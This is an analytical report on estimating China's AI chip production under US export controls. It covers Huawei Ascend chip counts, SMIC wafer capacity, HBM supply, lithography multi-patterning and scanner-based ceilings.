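# How to estimate a country's output of AI chips under export controls

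## What is being counted, and how an AI chip is made

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training or running AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and of the machines and parts needed to make them. Chinese firms still make AI chips, chiefly the Ascend series from the electronics company Huawei, but they rarely publish how many, so outsiders have to estimate. Their estimates can differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the number at 805,000.

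Two people can reach estimates that far apart because they disagree about the facts, such as how many of a factory's products work, or because they are counting different things. Telling which requires knowing how a chip is made and at which stages it might be counted.

### From wafer to finished chip

Making an AI chip starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A factory called a foundry builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, other machines etch the pattern into the surface or deposit new material, and inspection tools check for flaws. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles, which the factory cuts apart. Each rectangle is called a die, and the dies that do the computing are called logic dies.

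Logic dies for AI are very large. The one in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 665.61 mm², and about 80 of them fit on a wafer, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early-2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The wafer's area equals that of about 106 dies, but rectangular dies can't fill the edge of a round wafer. Many of the 80 will not work, because defects occur at random across the wafer and a larger die is more likely to contain one.

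Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which a memory maker produces in a different factory. HBM is a stack of eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The memory maker etches vertical channels through the dies, grinds them down to a few tens of microns and bonds them together.

The packaging firm then sets the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring links them through thousands of short connections. Some packages fail at this point, with working dies and memory already inside them. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of Ascend 910Cs survived packaging. Epoch AI, a research institute that published a detailed model of Huawei's output in 2026, assumes 80 per cent and allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip.

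In everyday use, "chip" can mean a bare die or the packaged device. An estimate of output has to count packaged devices, because nobody can train a model on a bare die.

### Who does each step in China, and what the controls restrict

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, produces most of the logic dies made in China. CSIS found that in early 2025 SMIC's SN2 plant in Shanghai was the only Chinese factory with a working line at 7 nm, the name of a generation (or "node") of chipmaking technology. SMIC calls its 7 nm process N+2, and Epoch AI expects the newer Ascend 950 to use a denser successor, N+3. Other Chinese manufacturers may join SMIC. Patel and colleagues describe factories Huawei is building for itself, and FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, cites reports that another foundry, Hua Hong, is expected to take on some of SMIC's work for Huawei.

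It is much less clear who makes the memory. The candidates are CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and the smaller XMC. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, no Chinese firm could produce HBM in volume, CXMT's latest version had only reached samples and trial production, and Huawei did not say who made the HBM it was shipping. Yet Chinese data centres were by then running on the Ascend 950DT, a chip that needs HBM, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. Huawei is therefore getting some HBM, and any estimate of chip output has to make an assumption about its source.

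China is strong in packaging, and several of its big firms (JCET, Tongfu, Huatian) have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. SJ Semiconductor may be the most important packaging firm for AI chips. SMIC and JCET founded it in 2014, and SMIC sold its stake in 2021, which many observers saw as an attempt to keep the firm clear of US restrictions. Packaging that combines several dies grew from 5.3 per cent of SJ Semiconductor's revenue in 2022 to more than 56 per cent by mid-2025, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026).

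The export controls reach most of this chain:

- **Lithography.** The Netherlands has barred its toolmaker ASML from selling China machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) since 2019, and the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.
- **Other factory tools.** The United States restricts tools for etching, deposition and inspection. CSIS judged that a shortage of these, more than of lithography machines, had been holding SMIC back.
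- **Memory.** Washington announced a ban on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024.
- **Foreign factories.** A US rule of January 2025 makes foreign foundries and packagers presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. A second rule narrowed their ways around that presumption from 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

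SMIC's remaining option is to expose each wafer several times on DUV machines. This costs more and ruins more dies, but it works well enough to make Ascend chips. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop further ASML sales to China and end the servicing of machines already there, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The American rules single out a group of arms-embargoed states that includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This report uses China as its example because nearly all the public evidence concerns it. China has a chain of factories to measure, and companies publish information about them. CXMT files quarterly reports, SJ Semiconductor has published a prospectus, ASML breaks out its Chinese sales, and Huawei announces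 its chips years ahead. The same method would work, with different numbers, for another country that has its own foundries and memory plants.

### Fixing the quantity

The easiest mistake is to count dies as chips. The four Ascend models that matter for 2024 to 2026 use different amounts of silicon and memory.

| Chip | Logic dies | Memory | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1, about 665 mm² | 64 GB | 4 |
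| Ascend 910C | 2, about 665 mm² each | 128 GB | 8 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2, about 400 mm² each | 128 GB | probably none |
| Ascend 950DT | 2, about 400 mm² each | 144 GB, or 96 GB in a smaller version | 4 |

The sizes and capacities come from Epoch AI. The stack counts for the first two chips are their capacities divided by 16 GB, the size of the stacks that Chinese firms had stockpiled. The count of eight for the 910C is consistent with Patel and colleagues' estimate that 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million chips. A million working 910-series dies could become a million 910Bs, which use one die each, or half a million 910Cs, which use two. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's dies smaller to get more working ones from SMIC.

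Sources disagree about whether the 950PR uses HBM. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by a Huawei executive, said it uses Huawei's own low-cost HBM, and Tom's Hardware lists 112 GB of HBM on the first card to use the chip. Epoch AI concludes that the memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that CXMT already made in bulk when 950PR production began. It notes that the bandwidth is half that of the 910C and that, in a picture that purports to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies for HBM. The picture is weak evidence, but the supply argument is good, since hardly any Chinese HBM existed when production began. If the 950PR does need HBM, the 750,000 units in Epoch AI's model for 2026 compete for the scarcest part in the chain.

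Capacity, production and shipments also get mixed up. Capacity is what a factory could make, which may be much more than the number of chips that get finished. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That was nearly twice as many chips as they thought Huawei would finish, because there was no memory for the rest. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below" his figure. Bloomberg Law paraphrased this as what Huawei "will be able to make", which turned an upper limit into a single number.

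An estimate also depends on whose chips it counts. Huawei is the largest Chinese designer, with roughly 80 per cent of domestic AI computing power in Epoch AI's model, but Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are expanding too, and they draw on the same memory supply. A count of Huawei's chips alone is therefore a minimum for the country.

Where the parts were made matters as much. Total output includes every AI chip that the country's firms finish, while fully domestic output includes only those whose logic dies and memory were both made at home. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, and memory from the Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix, so a chip can count towards China's total even if neither of its main parts is Chinese. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates a total of 1.5 million Ascends, of which about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The fully domestic count is nearer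 990,000 if the 950PR's memory comes from CXMT and its logic dies from SMIC.

The last source of error is timing. Analysts usually state a growing factory's capacity as an exit rate, the level it reaches at the end of the year, which is higher than the year's average. Suppose a factory starts 1,000 wafers a month until the end of June and 3,000 a month from July. Each wafer carries 80 dies, of which 40 work. Each chip needs two dies, and three-quarters of the packages survive, so a wafer yields 15 chips five months after it is started. Memory supply does not limit output, though two-thirds of the chips use foreign memory stacks.

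| What somebody might report | Sum | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers started that year | 24,000 × 80 | 1,920,000 |
| Working dies from those wafers | 24,000 × 40 | 960,000 |
| Yearly chip capacity at the December rate | 3,000 × 12 × 15 | 540,000 |
| Chips from the wafers started that year | 24,000 × 15 | 360,000 |
| Chips that left packaging that year | 14,000 × 15 | 210,000 |
| Chips shipped, with 30,000 still in a warehouse | 210,000 − 30,000 | 180,000 |
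| Fully domestic chips that left packaging | 210,000 ÷ 3 | 70,000 |

The 14,000 in the fifth row comes from the five-month delay. Chips that leave packaging between January and December began as wafers between the previous August and July, so eleven months of wafers were started at the low rate and one month at the high rate. Every row is a legitimate count, yet the largest chip figure is almost eight times the smallest. In practice, when Epoch AI treated SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's HBM wafers as exit rates and added the five-month delay, its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM fell by a factor of four.

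The quantity to estimate is the number of working chips that leave packaging within a calendar year (the fifth row), first for Huawei and then for all of the country's designers, with the fully domestic number beside it. A 910B and a 910C each count as one chip despite their different speeds, so it helps to also convert the count into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 converts to 880,000 H100-equivalents.

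### The master formula

A chip needs all its parts at once, so output depends on whichever part runs out first:

chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

In symbols, C = y × min(D/d, S/s).

Suppose a firm has 1,000 good logic dies and 2,400 memory stacks. A 910C uses two dies and eight stacks, so the firm has enough dies for 500 chips but enough stacks for only 300. With a packaging yield of 75 per cent, it finishes 225 chips and has 400 good dies left over. Memory limits output, so more logic wafers would not increase it. If the firm instead makes the 950DT, which uses two dies and four stacks, it has enough stacks for 600 chips but enough dies for only 500. At the same yield it finishes 375 chips, and logic dies limit output.

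D takes the most effort to estimate. The calculation starts with the number of wafers that foundries begin each month for AI chips, checked against the number of lithography machines, and multiplies it by the number of dies per wafer and by the yield, the share of dies that work. It then adds any die bank, a stock of logic dies made earlier, which here means those TSMC made for Huawei. S is the country's own output of working stacks plus any that its firms stockpiled before the ban or have smuggled in since. The packaging yield y is estimated from what is known about the packaging lines, while the chip's design determines d and s.

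The formula has to be applied separately to each chip model because parts are not always interchangeable. For example, the stockpiled 16 GB stacks do not fit the 950DT. The formula also assumes that the packaging lines can handle everything that reaches them. If they cannot, the result is only an upper bound, a caveat that Epoch AI attaches to its own domestic estimates.

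## How many advanced wafers the factories can start, and how many go to AI chips

Estimating the supply of logic dies begins with how many 7 nm-class wafers SMIC starts each month, which the company does not publish. Outside estimates for the winter of 2025–26 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000.

### What SMIC publishes

SMIC reports its total capacity every quarter. At the end of September 2026 it was 1.116 million wafers a month, according to World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. That total is in 200 mm (8-inch) equivalents, because SMIC runs older factories that use 200 mm wafers as well as factories that use the 300 mm wafers AI chips are made on. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) counts each 300 mm wafer as 2.25 of the smaller ones, the ratio of their areas. Dividing by 2.25 converts the total to 300 mm equivalents, or 496,000 wafers a month.

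The conversion roughly matches SMIC's figures for the second quarter of 2026. Reported capacity rose from 1.078 million to 1.097 million, an increase of 19,000, or about 8,400 after the division. AnySilicon reported that SMIC's managers said they had added roughly 8,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity.

None of this shows the 7 nm share. SMIC could be starting 20,000 advanced wafers a month (4 per cent of its capacity) or 45,000 (9 per cent), and the total would look the same. SMIC's revenue breakdown doesn't help much either, because it has no category for data centres. In the third quarter consumer electronics brought in 40.6 per cent of wafer revenue, industry and cars 19.3, computers and tablets 18.3, smartphones 14.3, and connected and wearable devices 7.5. The Ascend dies must be counted somewhere in these five categories.

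Revenue sets a loose ceiling on how many advanced wafers SMIC could have sold. Wafers brought in 95.9 per cent of SMIC's $3.19 billion revenue that quarter, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, or about $3.06 billion. SMIC does not publish what Huawei pays per wafer, but TSMC's price is a rough guide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, and Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. At 80 dies to a wafer, that is at least 36,000 wafers, so Huawei paid at most about $14,000 each.

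If SMIC charges $10,000 per advanced wafer, selling 50,000 a month would bring in $1.5 billion a quarter. That is half of its wafer revenue and more than its phone and computer businesses bring in combined. Selling 25,000 a month would bring in a quarter of its wafer revenue, which is more plausible. This check is rough because SMIC may charge Huawei less or may not run its advanced lines at full capacity.

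### How analysts fill the gap

Some analysts estimate capacity from equipment purchases. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on factory tools in 2024, up 27 per cent from 2023 and from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But tools are often bought well before they are used, since Chinese firms rush to order years' worth before each new control takes effect. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, who told investors in early 2026 that SMIC had bought some key machines in advance without the supporting ones, so they might not form production lines that year. Analysts who rely on purchases would count those machines as capacity.

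Analysts can count factory buildings, which are harder to hide than machines. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, counted nine production factories at three firms linked to Huawei (SiEn, PXW and PST), eight of them for 300 mm wafers. It also cited satellite analysis suggesting that another firm, SWX, runs three more. Satellite pictures show a factory's size but not the process it uses, and SiEn specialises in chips for connected devices, few of which need a 7 nm process. A count of buildings therefore gives an upper limit on advanced wafer capacity in some later year.

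An analyst can estimate a lower limit on wafer production by counting the phones and AI chips that contain SMIC's 7 nm dies and calculating how many wafers those dies required. The count misses any dies left unused because of a memory shortage.

The rest comes from leaks. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) reports what sources told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on people familiar with the plans. Investment banks add figures from their own industry contacts. Tom's Hardware quotes a UBS client note, and Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that bank's forecast.

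### Why the figures disagree

All the figures below are 300 mm wafers a month.

| Estimate | What it covers | Latest level | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, in Reuters | All Chinese firms, 7 nm and 5 nm class | Under 20,000 in February 2026 | 100,000 in one to two years, a further 500,000 by 2030 |
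| Wall Street Journal, in World Journal | All Chinese firms, "advanced" | About 30,000 in 2025 | Over 500,000 by 2030 |
| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | "Advanced" factories, perhaps including 22 nm and 28 nm | 30,000–50,000 in 2025 | 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026, 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, in Zafar | SMIC wafers for AI chips only | – | 18,000 at best by 2027 |

The UBS row is the easiest to misuse because its figures could be either total capacity or capacity added each year. Tom's Hardware treats them as total capacity at 22 nm, 28 nm and below, and infers that SMIC's 7 nm lines must start far fewer wafers. But the UBS sentence it quotes is about "capacity expansion". If the figures are totals, capacity would have to almost triple during 2027 to reach 150,000. If they are additions, 30,000–50,000 in 2025 and 50,000–60,000 in 2026 leave a similar amount to add in 2027.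 The second reading fits better, and if it is right, the UBS note doesn't give total capacity for 2025.

The 2030 targets have a similar problem. Nikkei's sources cited an additional 500,000 wafers a month, and the Wall Street Journal's cited a total above 500,000. Either would match or exceed SMIC's current capacity across all processes. Growing from 30,000 to 500,000 advanced wafers a month in five years would require adding 94,000 a month each year, whereas Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 in 2026 across all processes. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) saw little room for SMIC to expand because imports of equipment and spare parts were limited and the switch to Chinese tools was disrupting its production lines. The 2030 numbers are ambitions and should not be used in an estimate.

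Estimates of present capacity still disagree. Timing may explain part of the gap between 45,000 and 30,000, since a factory that grew steadily from 15,000 to 45,000 during 2025 would average 30,000 over the year. But it can't explain Nikkei's figure, which described February 2026. The likelier explanation is that Nikkei's sources meant wafers being processed, while Patel and colleagues meant installed capacity, some of it waiting for missing tools. If so, the lower figures are better for estimating chip output.

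### From a monthly capacity to a year's wafers

An exit rate overstates a year's output more when the factory grew faster during that year. Two growth paths that both reach 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 show the difference.

The first path follows Patel and colleagues, with 45,000 at the end of 2025, and assumes 30,000 at the end of 2024 to keep the growth steady. The second follows Nikkei, staying at 20,000 through 2025, then growing steadily to 60,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2027.

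| Wafers counted for 2026 | 30,000 → 45,000 → 60,000 | 20,000 → 20,000 → 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end rate × 12 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Wafers started during 2026 | 630,000 | 480,000 |
| Wafers behind chips finished in 2026, five-month lag | 555,000 | 322,000 |
| Wafers behind chips finished in 2026, eight-month lag | 510,000 | 267,000 |

Two forecasters who agree exactly about December 2026 can therefore differ almost twofold about the wafers behind that year's chips.

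Epoch AI's five-month lag applies to memory wafers. For logic wafers, JP Morgan estimates about eight months from wafer start to packaged Ascend, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Eight months is the better choice for logic wafers, though the lag matters less when Huawei has spare dies to package while the new wafers are still in the factory.

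With an eight-month lag, a wafer started after April 2026 becomes a chip in 2027, so the newest factories add almost nothing to the 2026 count but could add a great deal to the 2027 count. TrendForce (2025), summarising the Financial Times, described one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips that would start production by the end of 2025 and two more due in 2026. At full capacity, the three could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Huawei denied planning its own factories, and it is unclear who owns these three, though Patel and colleagues believe Huawei does. In February 2026 Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only Chinese firm able to make 7 nm chips and said the Huawei-linked firms were building pilot lines. Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, may reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's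 #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

Utilisation, the share of capacity that a factory uses, makes a smaller difference. SMIC ran at 97.3 per cent across the whole company in the third quarter of 2026, but its advanced lines probably ran lower. According to World Journal's *中芯：AI算力供不應求 2027半導體產能非常緊缺*, SMIC expected its utilisation to slip in the fourth quarter partly because it was starting more engineering and research wafers. These wafers take up machine time but are not sold, and a foundry developing new 7 nm-class processes needs many of them. Deducting a tenth from capacity is a reasonable guess.

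### Who gets the wafers

China's advanced wafers are divided between AI chips and phone processors, and between Huawei and other designers. A workable starting assumption is that Huawei gets 75 per cent of them and uses half of its share for AI chips, so 37.5 per cent of the total goes to its Ascend chips.

There is little direct evidence for either share. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Huawei was the largest customer for SMIC's 7 nm-class lines (the text is reposted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*), but the largest customer could take 40 per cent of the output or 90. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, but Huawei's share of logic wafers could be different.

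Counting products is a better test. According to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, the research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34 per cent of the market. That implies a total market of about 2 million, of which other suppliers shipped roughly 740,000.

To convert these figures into wafers, suppose that each Huawei chip uses two dies the size of the 910C's, each rival chip uses one, 80 such dies fit on a wafer, and three-quarters of packages work. For phones, Epoch AI puts the area of Huawei's Kirin 9020 processor at 137 mm² and uses a 70 per cent yield as an illustration. About 460 of these processors fit on a wafer, so about 320 would work at that yield. Huawei ships tens of millions of phones a year, and 30 million is a plausible figure.

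| Product | Wafers a month if half of the large dies work | If a fifth work |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips | 6,400 | 15,900 |
| Huawei phone processors | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| Other designers' AI chips | 4,100 | 10,300 |
| Total | 18,300 | 34,000 |

Huawei's estimated share is 77 per cent in the first column and 70 per cent in the second, and AI chips take between 45 and 67 per cent of Huawei's wafers. These results are consistent with both assumptions. Several sources of error push the estimates in different directions: the Ascend 950's dies are smaller than the 910C's, some 910Cs contain TSMC dies, some rival chips come from foreign factories, and Huawei also makes processors for tablets and servers.

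Chips shipped in early 2026 began as wafers in mid-2025, and the range of 18,000 to 34,000 wafers a month includes the Wall Street Journal's figure of 30,000 for that year. Patel and colleagues' higher capacity estimate could still be right if many unfinished dies were piling up. A central estimate of 30,000 for 2025, with a range of 20,000 to 45,000, covers the credible evidence. If 37.5 per cent of those wafers go to Ascend chips, that is about 11,000 a month, with a range of 7,500 to 17,000.

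Rivals will compete with Huawei for wafers, putting pressure on its 75 per cent share. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. TrendForce says Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin also use N+2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, Cambricon alone wanted to ship about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, with only about a fifth of its largest dies working. On the same assumptions as above, that would need about 3,500 wafers a month. SMIC could supply them, but probably only by taking them from another customer. If Huawei moves its own production into the new plants, as Patel and colleagues expect, SMIC will have more room for Cambricon, and Huawei's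 share of SMIC's wafers will fall even if its share of the country's wafers does not.

The assumption that half of the wafers go to AI chips is less certain, because Huawei can change that share. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a relatively small part of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend chips, since small phone dies yield better and make more business sense. They also thought Huawei could make fewer phone processors without leaving China short of them, because Oppo and Xiaomi get theirs from TSMC.

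Smartphones fell from 21.5 to 14.3 per cent of SMIC's wafer revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but this does not mean that more wafers went to Ascends. Zhao attributed the weakness to phones and cheaper consumer products, and said SMIC was moving the freed capacity to specialty memory and power-management chips, which use older processes.

Morgan Stanley's forecast is a reason to be cautious about extending the shares into 2027. Applying them to Patel and colleagues' 80,000 wafers a month would give Huawei's AI chips 30,000, but the bank forecasts 18,000 at best for AI chips at SMIC. With the same shares, the bank's figure would imply a total of 48,000 wafers a month, barely more than Patel and colleagues thought SMIC already had at the end of 2025.

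## How many wafers the lithography machines allow

Counting lithography machines is a check on these capacity figures, because a factory cannot finish more wafers than its machines can print. For China, this limit is well above what SMIC seems to make today, so it does little to narrow estimates for 2025 or 2026. It is more useful for forecasts that run towards 2030.

### Why one layer needs several exposures

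A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a patterned plate called a mask and projects a shrunken image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest pattern it can print depends on the light's wavelength and on the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of a line. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV scanners are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, the product page for the model that matters most in China, gives a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35. Those figures set a theoretical half-pitch limit of 36 nm, and ASML lists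 a practical limit of 38 nm. Lines printed in one exposure therefore need a pitch of at least 76 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print much finer lines in one exposure.

A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor showed that SMIC's N+3 process has wires only 32.5 nm apart (James, 2026, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*). To place wires this close together with DUV light, a factory has to pattern a single layer in stages, a technique called multi-patterning.

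Double patterning halves the pitch. In one version, the factory prints every other line, etches those lines into the wafer, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In the self-aligned version, it prints once, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line and then removes the line, leaving two thin walls. Either method reduces a 76 nm pitch to about 38 nm. Quadruple patterning repeats the self-aligned process and reaches about 19 nm. The pitch of N+3's wires is between 19 and 38 nm, so SMIC needs quadruple patterning for them.

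The self-aligned method can only make straight parallel lines, so the factory has to expose the wafer again to cut them into useful shapes. Each extra exposure takes scanner time and requires another round of coating, baking, developing, etching and measuring. It also adds a risk that a stray particle will ruin a die or that the new pattern will land slightly off the old one. ASML promises that two NXT:1980Di machines will align their patterns to within 2.5 nm, a sixth of the width of an N+3 wire. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* points out that TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm chips without EUV, but with longer production times and probably lower yields.

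SMIC's resulting process, N+3, is dense but slow to run. It fits 113.4 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Xataka's *SMIC ya tiene lista la tecnología de fabricación de chips más avanzada*, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. It falls short of modern processes in speed and power efficiency, according to Shilov (2026), *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. Epoch AI expects the next version, N+4, to be only about 20 per cent denser.

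### How many exposures a wafer takes

An advanced wafer goes through lithography dozens of times, but only the finest layers need the best scanners. An earlier SemiAnalysis study, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), counted more than 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, about 40 of them critical. Simpler machines can print many of the others.

ASML counted 34 steps for a 7 nm process that uses only immersion machines and 9 for one that uses only EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. ASML probably left out the coarse layers, since 34 is close to the 40 critical ones. The 9 is an ideal, because real processes use EUV for some layers and DUV for the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a narrower comparison, in which the multi-patterned layers from the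 transistors up to the second layer of wiring need about 19 masks without EUV and about 10 with it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* gives three immersion exposures or one EUV exposure for a single critical wiring layer at 7 nm.

Exposure counts for 5 nm are scarcer, and SMIC has not published one for N+3. SMIC reached a pitch of 32.5 nm with quadruple patterning, which can go down to about 20 nm, as SemiWiki notes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi patterning problems grow* was therefore too pessimistic in expecting that a 5 nm process without EUV might need octuple patterning. A reasonable guess for N+3 is 60 immersion exposures, 50% more than N+2's 40.

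### The ceiling

A scanner's rating is the number of wafers it can expose once in an hour. A wafer that needs 40 exposures goes through 40 times, so:

wafers per month = scanners × rated wafers per hour × hours × share of time in use ÷ exposures per wafer

ASML (2015) rated the NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers an hour, and its product page lists an uptime above 97 per cent. In a month of about 730 hours, one machine could therefore make about 275 × 730 × 0.97 = 195,000 exposures, enough for about 4,870 wafers at 40 exposures each.

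No factory gets that much out of a scanner. ASML's ratings assume a light dose, and finer patterns often need more light, which takes longer. Patel and colleagues' 2023 study used 165 wafers an hour, half the 330 that ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* gives for a newer model. Halving the older model's 275 gives a slightly more cautious 137.5. Uptime also overstates printing time, because a working scanner still waits for wafers, changes masks and runs tests. Assuming it prints for 80 per cent of the hours in a month, it makes about 80,000 exposures, enough for 2,010 wafers.

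| Assumptions | Wafers a month per scanner | Scanners for 45,000 | Scanners for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rating, 97% of hours, 40 exposures | 4,870 | 10 | 21 |
| Half the rating, 80% of hours, 40 exposures | 2,010 | 23 | 50 |
| Half the rating, 80% of hours, 60 exposures | 1,340 | 34 | 75 |

The middle row is the best guess for N+2. The bottom row fits N+3, or a factory that prints even its coarse N+2 layers on immersion machines.

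The 2023 study gave a higher estimate for SMIC's first 7 nm factory. It assumed 15 scanners and 60 exposures per wafer, and concluded that the factory could easily make 30,000 wafers a month. Reaching that figure would require every scanner to print for all 730 hours in a month. If the scanners printed 80 per cent of the time, the factory would make 24,000 wafers a month.

Industry sources told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC had enough ASML immersion machines in total to make 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below. At 2,010 wafers a month per machine, that would take 43 machines, or somewhat fewer in practice because 14 nm wafers need fewer exposures. This is consistent with the "well over 30" machines that Patel and colleagues had heard of in 2023.

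### How many scanners China has

Outsiders estimate China's stock of scanners by adding up purchases. ASML publishes its sales by region every quarter, and customs records list the number and value of imported machines. The average price helps distinguish immersion scanners from cheaper dry ones, which print coarser layers.

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. IO+ reported in October 2026 that more than 300 ASML DUV machines were thought to be running in Chinese factories, and that Chinese firms had bought $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. An immersion machine costs nearly $90 million, according to a Bloomberg figure in TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). If all $13 billion had been spent on immersion machines,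 it would have covered about 145, but some of the money must have gone on dry machines.

The same conversion works for a single quarter. ASML sold €8.4 billion of machines in the third quarter of 2026, with 23 per cent of that going to China, according to Bakolia in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. China's share was about $2.1 billion, enough for at most 24 immersion scanners. If used only for N+2, they could support another 48,000 wafers a month.

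The main weakness of counting scanners is that not all of them will work on N+2. The same machine can print DRAM, 28 nm chips for cars and 7 nm chips for phones. CXMT also has no EUV and relies on immersion multi-patterning for its newer memory, and Tom's Hardware expects it to start about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Even if each wafer took only ten immersion exposures, CXMT would need 44 scanners for that volume. If 300 immersion scanners in China all worked on N+2, they could print 600,000 wafers a month, ten times the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC's advanced lines in 2026. A national count is therefore useful only with an estimate of how many scanners are in the advanced factories, and that estimate usually comes from leaks.

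### What the rules cover, and what they miss

American controls bar some tools from every buyer in China and others only from factories there that make advanced chips. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the country-wide rules stopped only the most advanced equipment, and that Chinese firms got around the narrower rules by disguising who they were.

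CSIS describes how this worked for SMIC. SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei factory in Dongguan legally bought American etching, deposition and inspection tools. SiEn and Pensun told the sellers they would only make chips less advanced than 14 nm, and both denied any link to Huawei. Much of the equipment sat unused, and in late 2024 they agreed to sell it to SMIC, which had received the tools it wanted by early 2025.

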